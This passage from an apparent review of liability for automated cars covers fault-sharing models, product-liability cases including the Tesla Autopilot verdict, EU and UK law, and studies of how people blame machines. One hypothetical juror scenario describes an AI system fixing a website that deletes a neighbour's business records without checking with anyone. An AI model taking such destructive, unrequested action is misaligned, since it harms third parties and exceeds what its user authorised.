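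Talley's solution is to increase damages to include the cost to pedestrians of taking care. In this example, the award would rise from 10,000 to 15,000, since 6 percent of 15,000 is 900. A court would probably struggle to calculate this amount, because most of the people who had to be careful would never appear before it. But the cost is real, so a car that forces everyone nearby to watch it closely is worse than its injury record suggests.

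The choice between these rules could also affect how many people use automated cars. Talley points out that strict liability, even with a defence, makes the automated car's side pay the remaining losses, which a careful human driver wouldn't have to pay under negligence. This could discourage people from switching to automated cars even when those cars are safer.

The model makes strong assumptions. It treats the designer and the owner as one party, and assumes that courts can measure everyone's care accurately. It also divides situations too sharply into those a car handles perfectly and those in which it is useless. The Tempe car, which detected Herzberg but misread her movements, fits neither description.

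### Whether safer cars make other drivers careless

Di, Chen and Talley (2020), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, simulate roads shared by human drivers and automated cars. A lawmaker first decides how strictly to judge each kind of driver. A manufacturer then chooses how good its cars' sensors will be, and human drivers decide how careful to be when they meet the cars. If an automated car and a human driver collide, the human's share of the loss is:

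human share = (k/c_H) / (k/c_H + 1/c_A)

Here c_H is the human's level of care, c_A is the car's, and k is how strict the law is with humans compared with cars, where 1 means equally strict. If the car is twice as careful as the human and k is 1, the human bears two-thirds of the loss. If k is 0.5 and the levels of care are the same as before, the human bears half.

With k fixed at 1, the manufacturer improves its cars as they become more common, and human drivers become less careful around them. Both trends reverse slightly once more than 70 percent of cars are automated. Even so, total crashes fall as the number of automated cars grows. If sensors become cheaper, the manufacturer buys better ones and human drivers take advantage of them, but the roads still become safer.

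Di and colleagues call any such fall in human care moral hazard, the economists' term for taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. Their definition is too broad to identify a problem, since it includes drivers who relax because extra care would no longer achieve much. The more worrying result comes from a simulation in which the manufacturer cares mainly about saving money on sensors. Human drivers then have to be more careful around automated cars, and crashes increase with the share of automated cars until it reaches about 40 percent of traffic.

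The simplest way to counter human carelessness in the model is to be stricter with humans. When Di and colleagues did this by setting k at 5, human drivers took more care, but the manufacturer could make its cars less careful. When k was 0.2, the cars became very careful and human drivers took less care. Total cost was lowest under a rule that was stricter with humans until automated cars made up more than half of traffic, and stricter with the cars after that.

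Di and colleagues conclude that a well-designed rule helps to prevent moral hazard among drivers. Their results support this only while most cars have human drivers. Once most cars are automated, the rule with the lowest total cost makes humans less careful than equal treatment would, because extra safety costs less to get from the cars. In another version of the model, crashes make the public think less of automated cars, which reduces their share of traffic. Of the three rules tested in that version, the one that was strict with the manufacturer (k = 0.2) produced the fewest crashes, at a total cost only slightly above the minimum.

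The simulation has one manufacturer, which makes fully automated cars with one type of sensor. Its human drivers always know which cars are automated, and getting used to those cars never makes them less careful around other people. The simulation therefore leaves out what may be the most serious danger, that drivers will learn bad habits from cars that always brake for them. Di and colleagues also chose the figures partly to ensure that the model had a single solution.

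Their comparison with real traffic misstates the human crash rate. They use a study in which 109 drivers had 69 crashes in 8,295 incidents, and give the rate as 0.08, but it is about 0.008. For Waymo's automated cars, they divide 25 collisions by 9,359 occasions on which a human had to take over, which gives 0.0027. The human rate is therefore about three times as high, rather than thirty. Even the corrected comparison is doubtful, because the incidents in the driver study and the takeovers in the Waymo data are different kinds of events.

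Other researchers have made similar predictions. Di and colleagues cite work by Chatterjee and Davis (2013) in which human drivers react more slowly and follow more closely as automated cars become more common, offsetting some of the safety benefit. They also cite Millard-Ball (2016), who argues that pedestrians may cross recklessly in front of automated cars because they expect them to stop. Both studies use game theory, so they show what people would do if they responded to incentives as modelled.

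Evidence from real roads is harder to interpret. Talley suggests that people who recognise driverless cars may exploit them, and cites a 2018 newspaper report about Arizonans attacking self-driving cars with rocks and knives. The attacks show hostility, not that people rely on the cars to protect them. The inattention of Uber's safety driver in Tempe is closer to what the models predict, but she had spent many hours in a car that seldom failed, while a pedestrian may see a driverless car for only a few seconds. A better test would compare how people cross in front of automated cars with obvious sensors and automated cars that look like any other car.

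## How product liability divides fault among designer, operator and victim

If people relax around machines that seldom fail, the designer of such a machine can predict that some of them will be inattentive when it fails. Product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods, requires designers to allow for this inattention. But it also lets courts count the inattention against the injured person, so the same lapse can be both a reason to hold the designer liable and a reason to reduce what the designer pays.

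### What makes a product defective

American lawyers distinguish three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's plans, like a car that leaves the factory with a cracked brake line. A design defect is a fault in the plans, so every unit has it. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger they might not recognise. Copies of a program are normally identical, so disputes about automated cars mostly concern design and warnings.

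The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the two tests Florida's courts use to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that omitting it made the product unreasonably dangerous.

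Foreseeable use includes some misuse. People stand on chairs to change light bulbs, and a manufacturer whose chairs collapse under them can't defend itself by arguing that chairs are meant for sitting. Inattention is even easier to foresee, because nobody can concentrate all the time. A designer can often protect every user by adding one safeguard, whereas users would have to be careful every time.

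A manufacturer doesn't have to make a product that can never hurt anyone, choose the safest possible design, or warn people about obvious dangers. A kitchen knife has to be sharp, and its maker isn't liable merely because people predictably cut themselves.

### Crashes that somebody else causes

In the 1960s, carmakers argued that they had no duty to protect people in collisions, because crashing is not a car's intended purpose. One federal appeals court accepted this argument in *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), but another rejected it in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968).

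Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan when a head-on collision drove the steering column back into his head. The column was a solid shaft that began slightly ahead of the front tyres, so a frontal impact could push it straight towards the driver. Larsen claimed that the column had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the collision. The court held that General Motors had to take reasonable care to limit injuries in collisions, because collisions are a frequent and inevitable result of normal driving. It sent the case back for trial without deciding whether the Corvair was defective.

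Under *Larsen*, the manufacturer is liable only for the additional injury. If a driver's injuries cost $500,000 and would have cost $50,000 in a car with a safer steering column, the manufacturer is responsible for $450,000. Whoever caused the collision may be liable for the whole amount.

It is less clear whether a driver's fault in causing the crash should reduce the manufacturer's $450,000. In *D'Amario v. Ford* (2001), the Florida Supreme Court held that it generally should not. It compared the carmaker to a doctor, who owes no less for negligent treatment when the patient's own carelessness put him in hospital. Florida's legislature rejected this approach in 2011 and told juries to consider the fault of everyone who contributed to the accident. The comparison has some force, since a crashworthy car is meant to protect people in crashes, including the many who cause them. But a doctor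 treats the patient after the accident, while a car's design and its driver's mistake produce the injury within the same second.

### Comparing a defect with carelessness

Before 1978, a victim's ordinary carelessness did not reduce a strict liability award in California. Someone who knew about a defect and unreasonably used the product anyway recovered nothing. *Daly v. General Motors* replaced both rules with comparative fault.

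Kirk Daly was driving an Opel on a Los Angeles freeway in 1970 when it struck the central barrier and spun. The door flew open and Daly was thrown out and killed. His family blamed an exposed push button on the door handle. General Motors produced evidence that Daly had been drinking and had not used the door lock or the seat belt, either of which would have kept him in the car. The jury found for the company.

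The Supreme Court of California ordered a new trial, because under the old law the jury should not have heard this evidence about Daly's conduct. It also decided that at the retrial and in future cases, juries should reduce an award when the victim was partly at fault.

The main objection was that a court can't compare a defect, which may be nobody's fault, with a person's carelessness. Justice Jefferson, who dissented on this point, likened the comparison to adding a quart of milk to a three-foot metal bar and calling the total 100 percent.

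The majority replied that a fair result mattered more than consistent terminology. Courts in shipping cases had long divided losses between the owner of an unseaworthy ship, who is strictly liable, and a careless sailor. The majority also thought it odd that a careless victim could recover the whole loss under strict liability but only part of it by proving the manufacturer negligent. It suggested that "equitable apportionment" might describe the process better than "comparative fault".

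This is a reasonable way to divide a loss, though it means a jury could assign 60 percent of the loss to a manufacturer that did nothing blameworthy.

*Daly* also distinguished between the safeguards a manufacturer supplies and a driver's use of them. In deciding whether the Opel was defective, the jury could consider the whole design, including the belts and locks. Whether Daly had used them affected only the size of the award. A designer can therefore defend a design by citing the safeguards it offered, but not by citing one driver's failure to use them.

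### The crash on Card Sound Road

*Benavides v. Tesla* applied these rules to a partly automated car. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered the car and controlled its speed, but it was a driver-assistance system, so McGee was supposed to watch the road throughout.

Autopilot's top speed on this kind of road was 45 mph. McGee overrode the cruise control by pressing the accelerator, and took the car to 62 mph. Just over a minute before the crash, the display showed a message that the cruise control would not brake. The car kept steering. McGee, who was on hold with an airline, then dropped his phone and reached down for it.

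The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far side. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the Tesla detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not brake or sound an alarm. Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before impact, giving only a visual alert. The car hit the Tahoe and pushed it into the couple, killing Benavides and seriously injuring Angulo.

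McGee admitted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 mph, that would have given him about 11 seconds. He told an emergency operator that he had been looking down.

### What was wrong with the car

The victims' lawyers alleged three main faults in the design. First, Tesla's manual told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let them switch it on anywhere it would work, including Card Sound Road. By 2019, Cadillac sold a system that worked only on suitable roads. The second alleged fault was that Tesla did too little to make drivers pay attention. The third was that the car failed to brake or warn McGee about obstacles it had detected.

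McGee's record supported the second allegation. If a driver ignored repeated warnings, Autopilot recorded a "strikeout" and shut down for the rest of the trip, but the driver could restore it by putting the car in park and driving on. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the day of the crash, and was one warning away from another strikeout. Tesla recorded the strikeouts but did not give him extra training or significantly restrict his use of the system. Alan Moore, one of the victims' experts, said Tesla should have suspended the steering feature for a week after three forced shutdowns.

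These strikeouts count against both McGee and Tesla. McGee had ignored many warnings, which makes his inattention harder to excuse. Tesla had equally clear evidence that its warnings were not working on him, so it could no longer reasonably expect him to pay attention. Percentages of fault can't represent this well, because they must add up to 100 even when the same evidence makes both parties more culpable.

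The lawyers also alleged a failure to warn. Tesla replied that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Judge Beth Bloom thought the question was instead whether people knew the danger of relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision. The name suggested more ability than the car had, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had claimed that cars using Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. McGee knew he was responsible for driving, but thought of the system as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

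A survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself. This doesn't show that McGee made the same mistake. But if even a small fraction of a large number of drivers make it, many people may be in danger, and a manufacturer that has seen the figure can foresee that danger.

### The verdict and Tesla's objections

After a three-week trial in August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It assigned no responsibility to the victims. McGee had already settled with them and was not a defendant, but he said at the trial that Autopilot had "failed" him, Claims Journal reported.

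The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million, of which $70 million was for Angulo. Tesla owed only its own 33 percent, since Florida no longer applies joint and several liability to such claims:

| | Total loss | Tesla's 33 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Both | $129 million | $42.6 million |

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss. This brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* puts the verdict at $329 million because it includes McGee's share of the losses.

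Tesla (2025) asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that McGee alone caused the crash, since he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator and his eyes off the road. It said that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped in those circumstances. It also warned that manufacturers would abandon safety features if they had to pay whenever a reckless driver misused one.

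The claim about other cars is a good answer to the complaint that the Tesla didn't brake, because Florida law requires juries to judge a design by the technology available when the product was made. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that a car that braked for objects outside its lane might also brake for imaginary ones and cause a rear-end collision.

That answer is weaker against the other two complaints. If Autopilot had refused to work on Card Sound Road, or had suspended McGee after his earlier strikeouts, he would have known that he had to steer, and might have left the phone on the floor. Tesla pointed out that he might have reached for it anyway, as many drivers of ordinary cars do. The victims' experts conceded this, and had no study showing that Autopilot makes people more likely to pick up dropped objects. Judge Bloom had left the point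 to the jury because the law required the victims to show only that a defect was probably a substantial cause, not that McGee would certainly have behaved differently.

Tesla's warning about safety features compares Autopilot with no Autopilot. The risk-utility test compares it with a reasonable alternative, such as the same system limited to suitable roads. Even if Autopilot prevents more deaths than it causes, that doesn't justify omitting an inexpensive safeguard that would save more lives. The warning is more persuasive if juries can't tell a badly designed safety feature from a good one that somebody bypassed.

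In February 2026, Judge Bloom upheld the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

### Punishing a company for a third of the fault

Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026 the appeal was still in the written-argument stage, and business groups were filing briefs supporting the company. Much of the dispute is about the punitive damages.

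The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, points out that the jury decided the case under strict liability, which requires no fault. Punitive damages in Florida require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or of gross negligence comparable to manslaughter. The group argues that Tesla met industry standards and kept improving its warnings. It also cites *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash.

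These arguments are serious because finding a defect doesn't establish that anyone behaved outrageously. The victims' lawyers needed separate evidence of culpability, and they relied on Musk's statements, earlier crashes and Tesla's handling of the data from McGee's car. Tesla replied that the judge had found no bad faith over the data and that Musk's remarks were mostly about future cars.

The foundation also argues that punishment is inappropriate when a third party was mainly responsible. This is the pie fallacy. Whether Tesla should be punished depends on whether it knowingly left a serious danger in its cars, and McGee's recklessness doesn't change that.

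The driver's share may still reduce the punishment through Florida's cap, which limits punitive damages in most cases to three times the compensation. Tesla argues that the court should apply the cap to its own share of the compensation, and that the US Constitution requires an even lower limit:

| Limit | Punitive damages |
|---|---|
| Three times the full losses ($387 million) | $200 million, as awarded |
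| Three times Tesla's share of the losses | $127.7 million |
| No more than Tesla's share of the losses | $42.6 million |

On Tesla's reading of the cap, McGee's carelessness would save the company more than $72 million in punitive damages. If the jury had found McGee only 10 percent responsible, the cap would have been about $348 million and the whole punitive award would have stood. The difference between these outcomes has nothing to do with how badly Tesla behaved, though a legislature may have good reasons to limit awards this way, such as making them predictable.

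### If the driver had been the one suing

Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, but most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. In most states, a driver who was 67 percent at fault would recover nothing.

Suppose McGee had suffered a $1 million injury and the jury had divided fault in the same way. He would have received $330,000 under the pure comparative fault rule that Florida applied at the time of the crash. Under the threshold that Florida added in 2023, which also covers product liability claims, he would have received nothing, even though the car and Tesla's decisions were the same.

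A jury might also have been less sympathetic. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury found that Tesla was not to blame. The verdict could reflect weaker evidence of a defect, so it doesn't prove that the claimant's identity made the difference.

Sometimes the driver and an innocent passenger both have claims. In September 2026, Tesla settled a case about a Model S that had hit a parked fire truck in California while using Autopilot (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). The driver died and his brother, in the passenger seat, was badly hurt, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026, *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*). If the case had gone to trial, any negligence by the driver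 could have reduced the award for his death, but it would not have counted as his brother's fault.

Another settlement meant that no jury judged a bystander's conduct. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that Johna Story, 71, got out of her car on an Arizona highway to direct traffic around an earlier crash. A Tesla using the company's more advanced driver-assistance system hit and killed her. Standing on a highway is normally careless, but a jury might have excused it because she was trying to prevent another collision.

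The threshold can weaken a manufacturer's incentive to install safeguards against inattention in particular. In *Daly*, the court answered the worry about incentives by saying that a manufacturer can't assume its victims will be careless. That reasoning fits a door latch, which protects careful and careless drivers alike, but a system that monitors attention mainly protects inattentive drivers. If juries usually put most of the blame on those drivers, a manufacturer that omits the system can expect to pay them nothing. Only claims by passengers and bystanders would then give it a financial reason to install one.

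### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 gives bystanders stronger protection. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules continue to cover older products. Member states must write the new rules into national law.

The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for death, injury and some other losses caused by a product that lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. It counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A court judging a product's safety must consider how the product may change as it learns. The company that made a faulty component, such as a car's vision software, can be liable alongside the carmaker.

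It also covers inattention. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which the preamble says includes a machine user's foreseeable lack of concentration and the foreseeable behaviour of children. The preamble adds that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A European version of McGee's case would therefore begin with a rule that favours the victims, though they would still have to show that the car was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A court can presume either point if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

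Three rules then divide the loss:

- If several companies are liable under the directive for the same damage, the victim can claim the whole sum from any of them (Article 12).
- A company can't pay less because a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage (Article 13(1)).
- A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault (Article 13(2)).

If a European court made the same findings as the Florida jury, the manufacturer would owe Benavides's estate and Angulo the full value of their losses instead of 33 percent, and could then try to recover part of that sum from the driver under national law. The directive does not provide for punitive damages. A driver who sued for his own injuries could still lose some or all of his compensation, because Article 13 sets no percentages or threshold.

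The three approaches give a designer different incentives. Suppose a system for monitoring attention costs $30 per car and would prevent an average of $100 in injuries, $60 of them to inattentive drivers and $40 to bystanders. If courts always put two-thirds of the fault on the driver, a manufacturer that leaves the system out can expect to pay these amounts per car:

| Rule | To drivers | To bystanders | Total |
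|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault, each party pays its own share | $20 | $13 | $33 |
| The same, but drivers over 50 percent at fault get nothing | $0 | $13 | $13 |
| Bystanders recover in full from the manufacturer | $20 | $40 | $60 |

Under the second rule, leaving the system out is cheaper, even though the system would prevent injuries costing more than three times as much as it does. The third row assumes that the manufacturer recovers nothing from careless drivers. If it could always recover their share, the total would fall back to $33.

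Software updates complicate the division, because a car's safety may depend on whether its owner installs them. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep the car safe. If the manufacturer supplied the update but the owner didn't install it, the preamble says the manufacturer should not be liable for the lack of that update. It also gives negligent failure to install an update as an example of fault that can reduce the injured person's compensation.

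A pedestrian hit by the car is in a different position, since she had no control over its software. If the car was already defective when the manufacturer sold it, the owner's failure to install a later repair doesn't reduce her claim against the manufacturer, because the owner is a third party. If the car became unsafe only later, for example because hackers discovered a new way to attack it, the manufacturer may escape liability if it supplied an update in time. She would then have to rely on a claim against the owner.

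### Britain: the insurer pays first

Under Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the victim of an automated vehicle doesn't have to prove a defect. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate anyone who is hurt, including the person in the driving seat. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. This leaves any expensive argument about software to the insurer, which has more money and expertise than the victim.

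The victim's own fault still reduces the payment, under the same 1945 Act that courts apply to ordinary accidents. That Act requires courts to compare the victim's fault with somebody else's, which is difficult when the only other party is an insurer that did nothing wrong. The 2018 Act therefore requires courts to treat the vehicle's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault. A court can then weigh a pedestrian's failure to look against the car's failure to brake, much as it would if a human had been driving. This is a more open version of the compromise in *Daly*, and it is clearly not a finding that the insurer is culpable.

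A person in charge of the vehicle recovers nothing if the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting it drive itself when that wasn't appropriate. A policy may also exclude the insured person's own injuries if the accident resulted directly from her failure to install an update she knew, or ought to have known, was critical to safety. This exclusion can be harsher than comparative fault, because one omission may defeat her whole claim. The insurer must still pay an injured pedestrian, but may recover the money from the policyholder who neglected the update.

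The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with criminal responsibility. Before the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving, a company must take responsibility for how it drives. The Act's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. While the system is driving, the person in the driving seat (the "user-in-charge") is immune from prosecution for offences arising from how the vehicle drives. She must take over if the vehicle signals her to, and loses the immunity once the time allowed has passed. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts.

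The immunity is meant to stop the nearest human from being blamed for a failure they had little control over. But a user who sees that the car is about to hit a child, has time to brake and does nothing may deserve a great deal of blame even if she has committed no offence.

Neither Act would have applied to a crash like McGee's, because his car only assisted his driving. In Britain he would have been liable as the driver, and his insurer would normally have paid the victims in full. Vasquez was supervising a test vehicle and would not have had the immunity either.

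The liability rules in the 2018 Act came into force in April 2021, but they covered only vehicles on an official list. That list was still empty when Parliament passed the second Act in May 2024. In June 2025, the government said it would allow small commercial pilot schemes for driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 and implement the 2024 Act in full in the second half of 2027.

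## How people divide blame among machine, maker, user and victim

In Britain, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and can argue about the software afterwards. In the United States, these disputes often go to a jury, and the victim's compensation may depend heavily on the percentages of fault the jurors assign. Researchers study how people make such judgments by describing imaginary accidents and asking them who is to blame.

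### Cars with two drivers

In five studies between 2016 and 2019, Awad and Levine (2020) asked Americans about a car that kills a pedestrian. In most versions the car has two drivers, each a human or a machine. The first drives, and the second monitors the first and is supposed to correct its mistakes.

There were two kinds of accident. In a "bad intervention", the first driver is on a safe course and the second steers into the pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the first driver heads for the pedestrian and the second does nothing, although swerving would have harmed nobody. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much each driver was to blame and how much each caused the death. Some rated the company that made the car instead of the car.

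An early version of the paper, by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, gives the average ratings from a study of 786 people, with blame and causation combined:

| First driver and monitor | Bad intervention | Missed intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Human, then machine | 19 and 84 | 78 and 53 |
| Machine, then human | 16 and 87 | 57 and 73 |
| Two humans | 21 and 84 | 74 and 74 |
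| Two machines | 22 and 81 | 68 and 69 |

When only one driver made a mistake, people mainly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human. The machine's blame rating was 11 to 15 points lower when it worked with a human, but the human's rating changed little when the other driver was a machine.

The pie fallacy doesn't fully explain this. The blame ratings for two drivers who both made mistakes add up to about 130 or more, so participants weren't dividing a fixed amount of blame. If they had simply thought that a partner's mistake reduces one's own blame, they would have blamed the human less too.

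The gap between human and machine also varied widely. It was about 17 points in two of the studies and 11 in a third, which presented the crash as a news story. It was only 2.6 points in the largest study, which had a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people, and 3.6 points in a study where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. The early version of the paper reported no effect in the pedestrian study, but the published analysis used a simpler statistical model and left out the participants who had rated a programmer.

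Awad and Levine expect juries to be too lenient with manufacturers when human and machine both make mistakes, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed to compensate. A gap of 2.6 points is weak support for that prediction. Calling the gap a bias also assumes that human and machine deserve equal blame. Surveys can help predict what juries will do, but they can't establish how blame should be divided. A person who had ten seconds to brake may deserve more blame than the car's designer, while someone who had one second may deserve none.

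People's ratings may also not match how much control the human had. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) calculate how much a human influences what an automated system does, and find that the influence is often small even when the human has major tasks. Yet Awad and colleagues found that the occupant of a fully automated car, who had no control, received an average rating of 33 after a missed intervention. In *Blame of crash causation across varying levels of vehicle automation* (2019), 37.4 percent of students blamed the driver in a fully automated scenario.

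These results fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, but people may also be reluctant to give anyone connected with a death a rating of zero. Even the maker of an ordinary car received a rating of 36 when the car's human driver failed to swerve.

### Drivers on their own

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, compared a human driving alone with a machine driving alone and reached a different result. In two studies, 198 and 317 participants read several stories in which a driver's mistake caused a crash. The stories were identical except that the driver was human for some participants and a machine for others. Overall, people blamed the machine more.

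Some situations were simple and others complex, and the second study added unfamiliar ones, such as having to cross the central line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle. Participants assigned less blame in harder situations. In the second study, the average blame per story was about 73 out of 100 for simple situations, 61 for unfamiliar ones and 47 for complex ones. But participants made no extra allowance for machines in unfamiliar situations, which are particularly hard for machines.

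Franklin and colleagues found that participants thought a machine was slightly more likely than a human driver to make a mistake, so they don't seem to have blamed the machine more because they expected it to drive better. People may instead hold machines to a higher standard, even if they doubt that machines can meet it.

The two groups of researchers disagree partly because they compared different things. A machine driving alone has no human partner to take some of the blame. But this doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Awad and Levine also included cars with a single driver, and the lone human and the lone machine both received an average rating of 76 after a missed intervention. A study led by Peng Liu found that even in cars with shared control, people blamed the automation more when they compared a crash caused by the automated system with one caused by the human (Society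 for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*).

Blame may also depend on how much people know about the crash. In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) told 2,647 people about a collision at a busy junction that injured the driver of another car. The first description was deliberately vague, and participants gave a self-driving car an average blame rating of 64 and a human taxi driver 60. They then learned five more facts, including whether the driver could have foreseen the crash and had tried to prevent it. After that, the average ratings for human and machine no longer differed noticeably.

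Participants blamed drivers less if the drivers had tried to prevent the crash. Every version ended in the same collision, so the difference in blame came from the drivers' effort rather than the result.

This study is also one of the few to ask about the victim. People gave the injured driver an average blame rating of 26 if the other car drove itself and 21 if a human was driving it, although the description of the victim was the same. When the other car drove itself, participants may have filled the gaps in the story by assuming that the injured driver had made a mistake. They also blamed the company behind the self-driving car more than the taxi driver's company (68 against 35).

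A more direct test would keep the machine's failure the same and vary how careful the victim was. None of these three groups did that, so their results don't show whether people think better of a designer when the victim was careless.

### When jurors can't blame the machine

These experiments allowed people to blame the machine, but a court can't find a machine at fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people divide that blame when they can't assign it to the machine. They asked 199 Americans with university degrees to act as jurors. Each first had to pass a test on a simplified legal definition of fault, which covers careless conduct that helped cause a foreseeable harm.

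The four scenarios each involved a loss of $100,000. In each, three parties besides the AI system might be at fault: the victim, the person using the system, and the "deployer", the company that had developed and released it.

- In the fake kidnapping, a fan clones an influencer's voice and shares the recordings online. A scammer plays one of them to her husband, who sends money without calling her.
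- In the weight-loss plan, a man with a kidney condition follows an AI-generated diet and a friend's advice to fast. He ignores the system's warning to see a doctor.
- In the leaked manuscript, an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long passages for strangers.
- In the data loss, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website. It deletes a neighbour's business records, which the neighbour had stored on the same server without labels or backups.

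Each juror judged two scenarios in three phases. In the first phase, they divided 100 percent of the fault among all four parties. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person, and the jurors divided the fault among the other three. In the last phase, the jurors learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and divided the fault again.

Of the 190 jurors analysed on this question, 69 (36 percent) blamed the AI system itself in at least one scenario. They did so most often when the deployer had also helped to cause the harm, as with the manuscript (about 40 percent of judgments) and the data loss (37 percent). They did so less often for the kidnapping (16 percent) and the weight-loss plan (10 percent).

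The jurors explained their decisions with different ideas of what the machine is. One put 65 percent of the fault for the data loss on the AI system because it had deleted the files without checking with anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another put 35 percent on the system but added that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it to, which sounds more like a reason to blame the deployer. Jurors who saw AI as more like a person were not clearly more likely to blame it.

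### Two measures of blame leakage

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for blame that moves from the AI system to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. For their absolute measure, they assume that the deployer should take over the AI system's whole share, and they count any overall increase for the victim and user as leakage. For their proportional measure, they assume that all three remaining shares should grow by the same factor, and they count only what the victim and user receive beyond that.

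One juror's judgment of the leaked manuscript shows how they work:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juror's first division | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the deployer takes the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If all three shares grow in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | – |
| Juror's second division | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

On the absolute measure, the victim gained 15 points and the user 10, so the leakage is 25 points. The proportional measure divides each original share by 0.85 to get the expected share, because the three parties together held 85 percent. The victim's share is 13.2 points higher than expected and the user's is 3.8 points higher, so the leakage is 17 points.

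Both results are larger than the 15 points the AI system had at the start because the juror also reduced the deployer's share from 40 to 30 percent. Some of this "leakage" was therefore blame the juror had originally placed on the deployer.

Two other jurors began with the same division. One moved to 10, 55 and 35 percent, which is no leakage on either measure. The other moved to 12, 47 and 41 percent. This is 8 points of absolute leakage but no proportional leakage, because the juror only scaled up the original shares.

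Jurors like the last one explain why the two measures give such different totals. Absolute leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI system, or 73 percent. It went only to the victim in 23 of them, only to the user in 31 and to both in 17. Proportional leakage occurred in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27 percent. (The proportional measure can't be applied to the other two, in which the AI system had received all the blame.)

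The 73 percent figure depends on the view that the deployer should answer for everything its system does. A good legal argument supports this view, because an employer normally takes on an employee's whole share of the fault. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania jury put 19 percent of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for the combined 64 percent. Nguyen and colleagues don't fully commit to treating AI systems the same way. The proportional measure follows the method American law commonly uses to redistribute the share of a party who can't pay.

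The lower figure is better evidence that jurors shift blame to victims and users in particular. The higher figure is more useful for estimating how often victims and users would fare worse than under a rule that held deployers responsible for their systems. Both figures may include changes that jurors would have made simply because they were asked again. There was no comparison group to measure this, since every juror was told that the AI system couldn't be at fault.

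### Whether jurors adjust fault to reach a result

Under the complete bar or a 50 percent threshold, a single percentage point can determine whether a victim receives anything. Jurors who know this might choose their percentages to get the result they want.

The experiment suggests that people are much better at ranking the parties by fault than at deciding how much fault each one bears. Before dividing the fault, jurors said whether each party had a duty to prevent the harm and whether it could have done so. When a juror thought more of these conditions applied to one party than to another, the juror gave the first party at least as much fault in 84 percent of comparisons. But when a juror gave the same answers for two parties, their shares of the fault were within 10 points of each other only 37 percent of the time.

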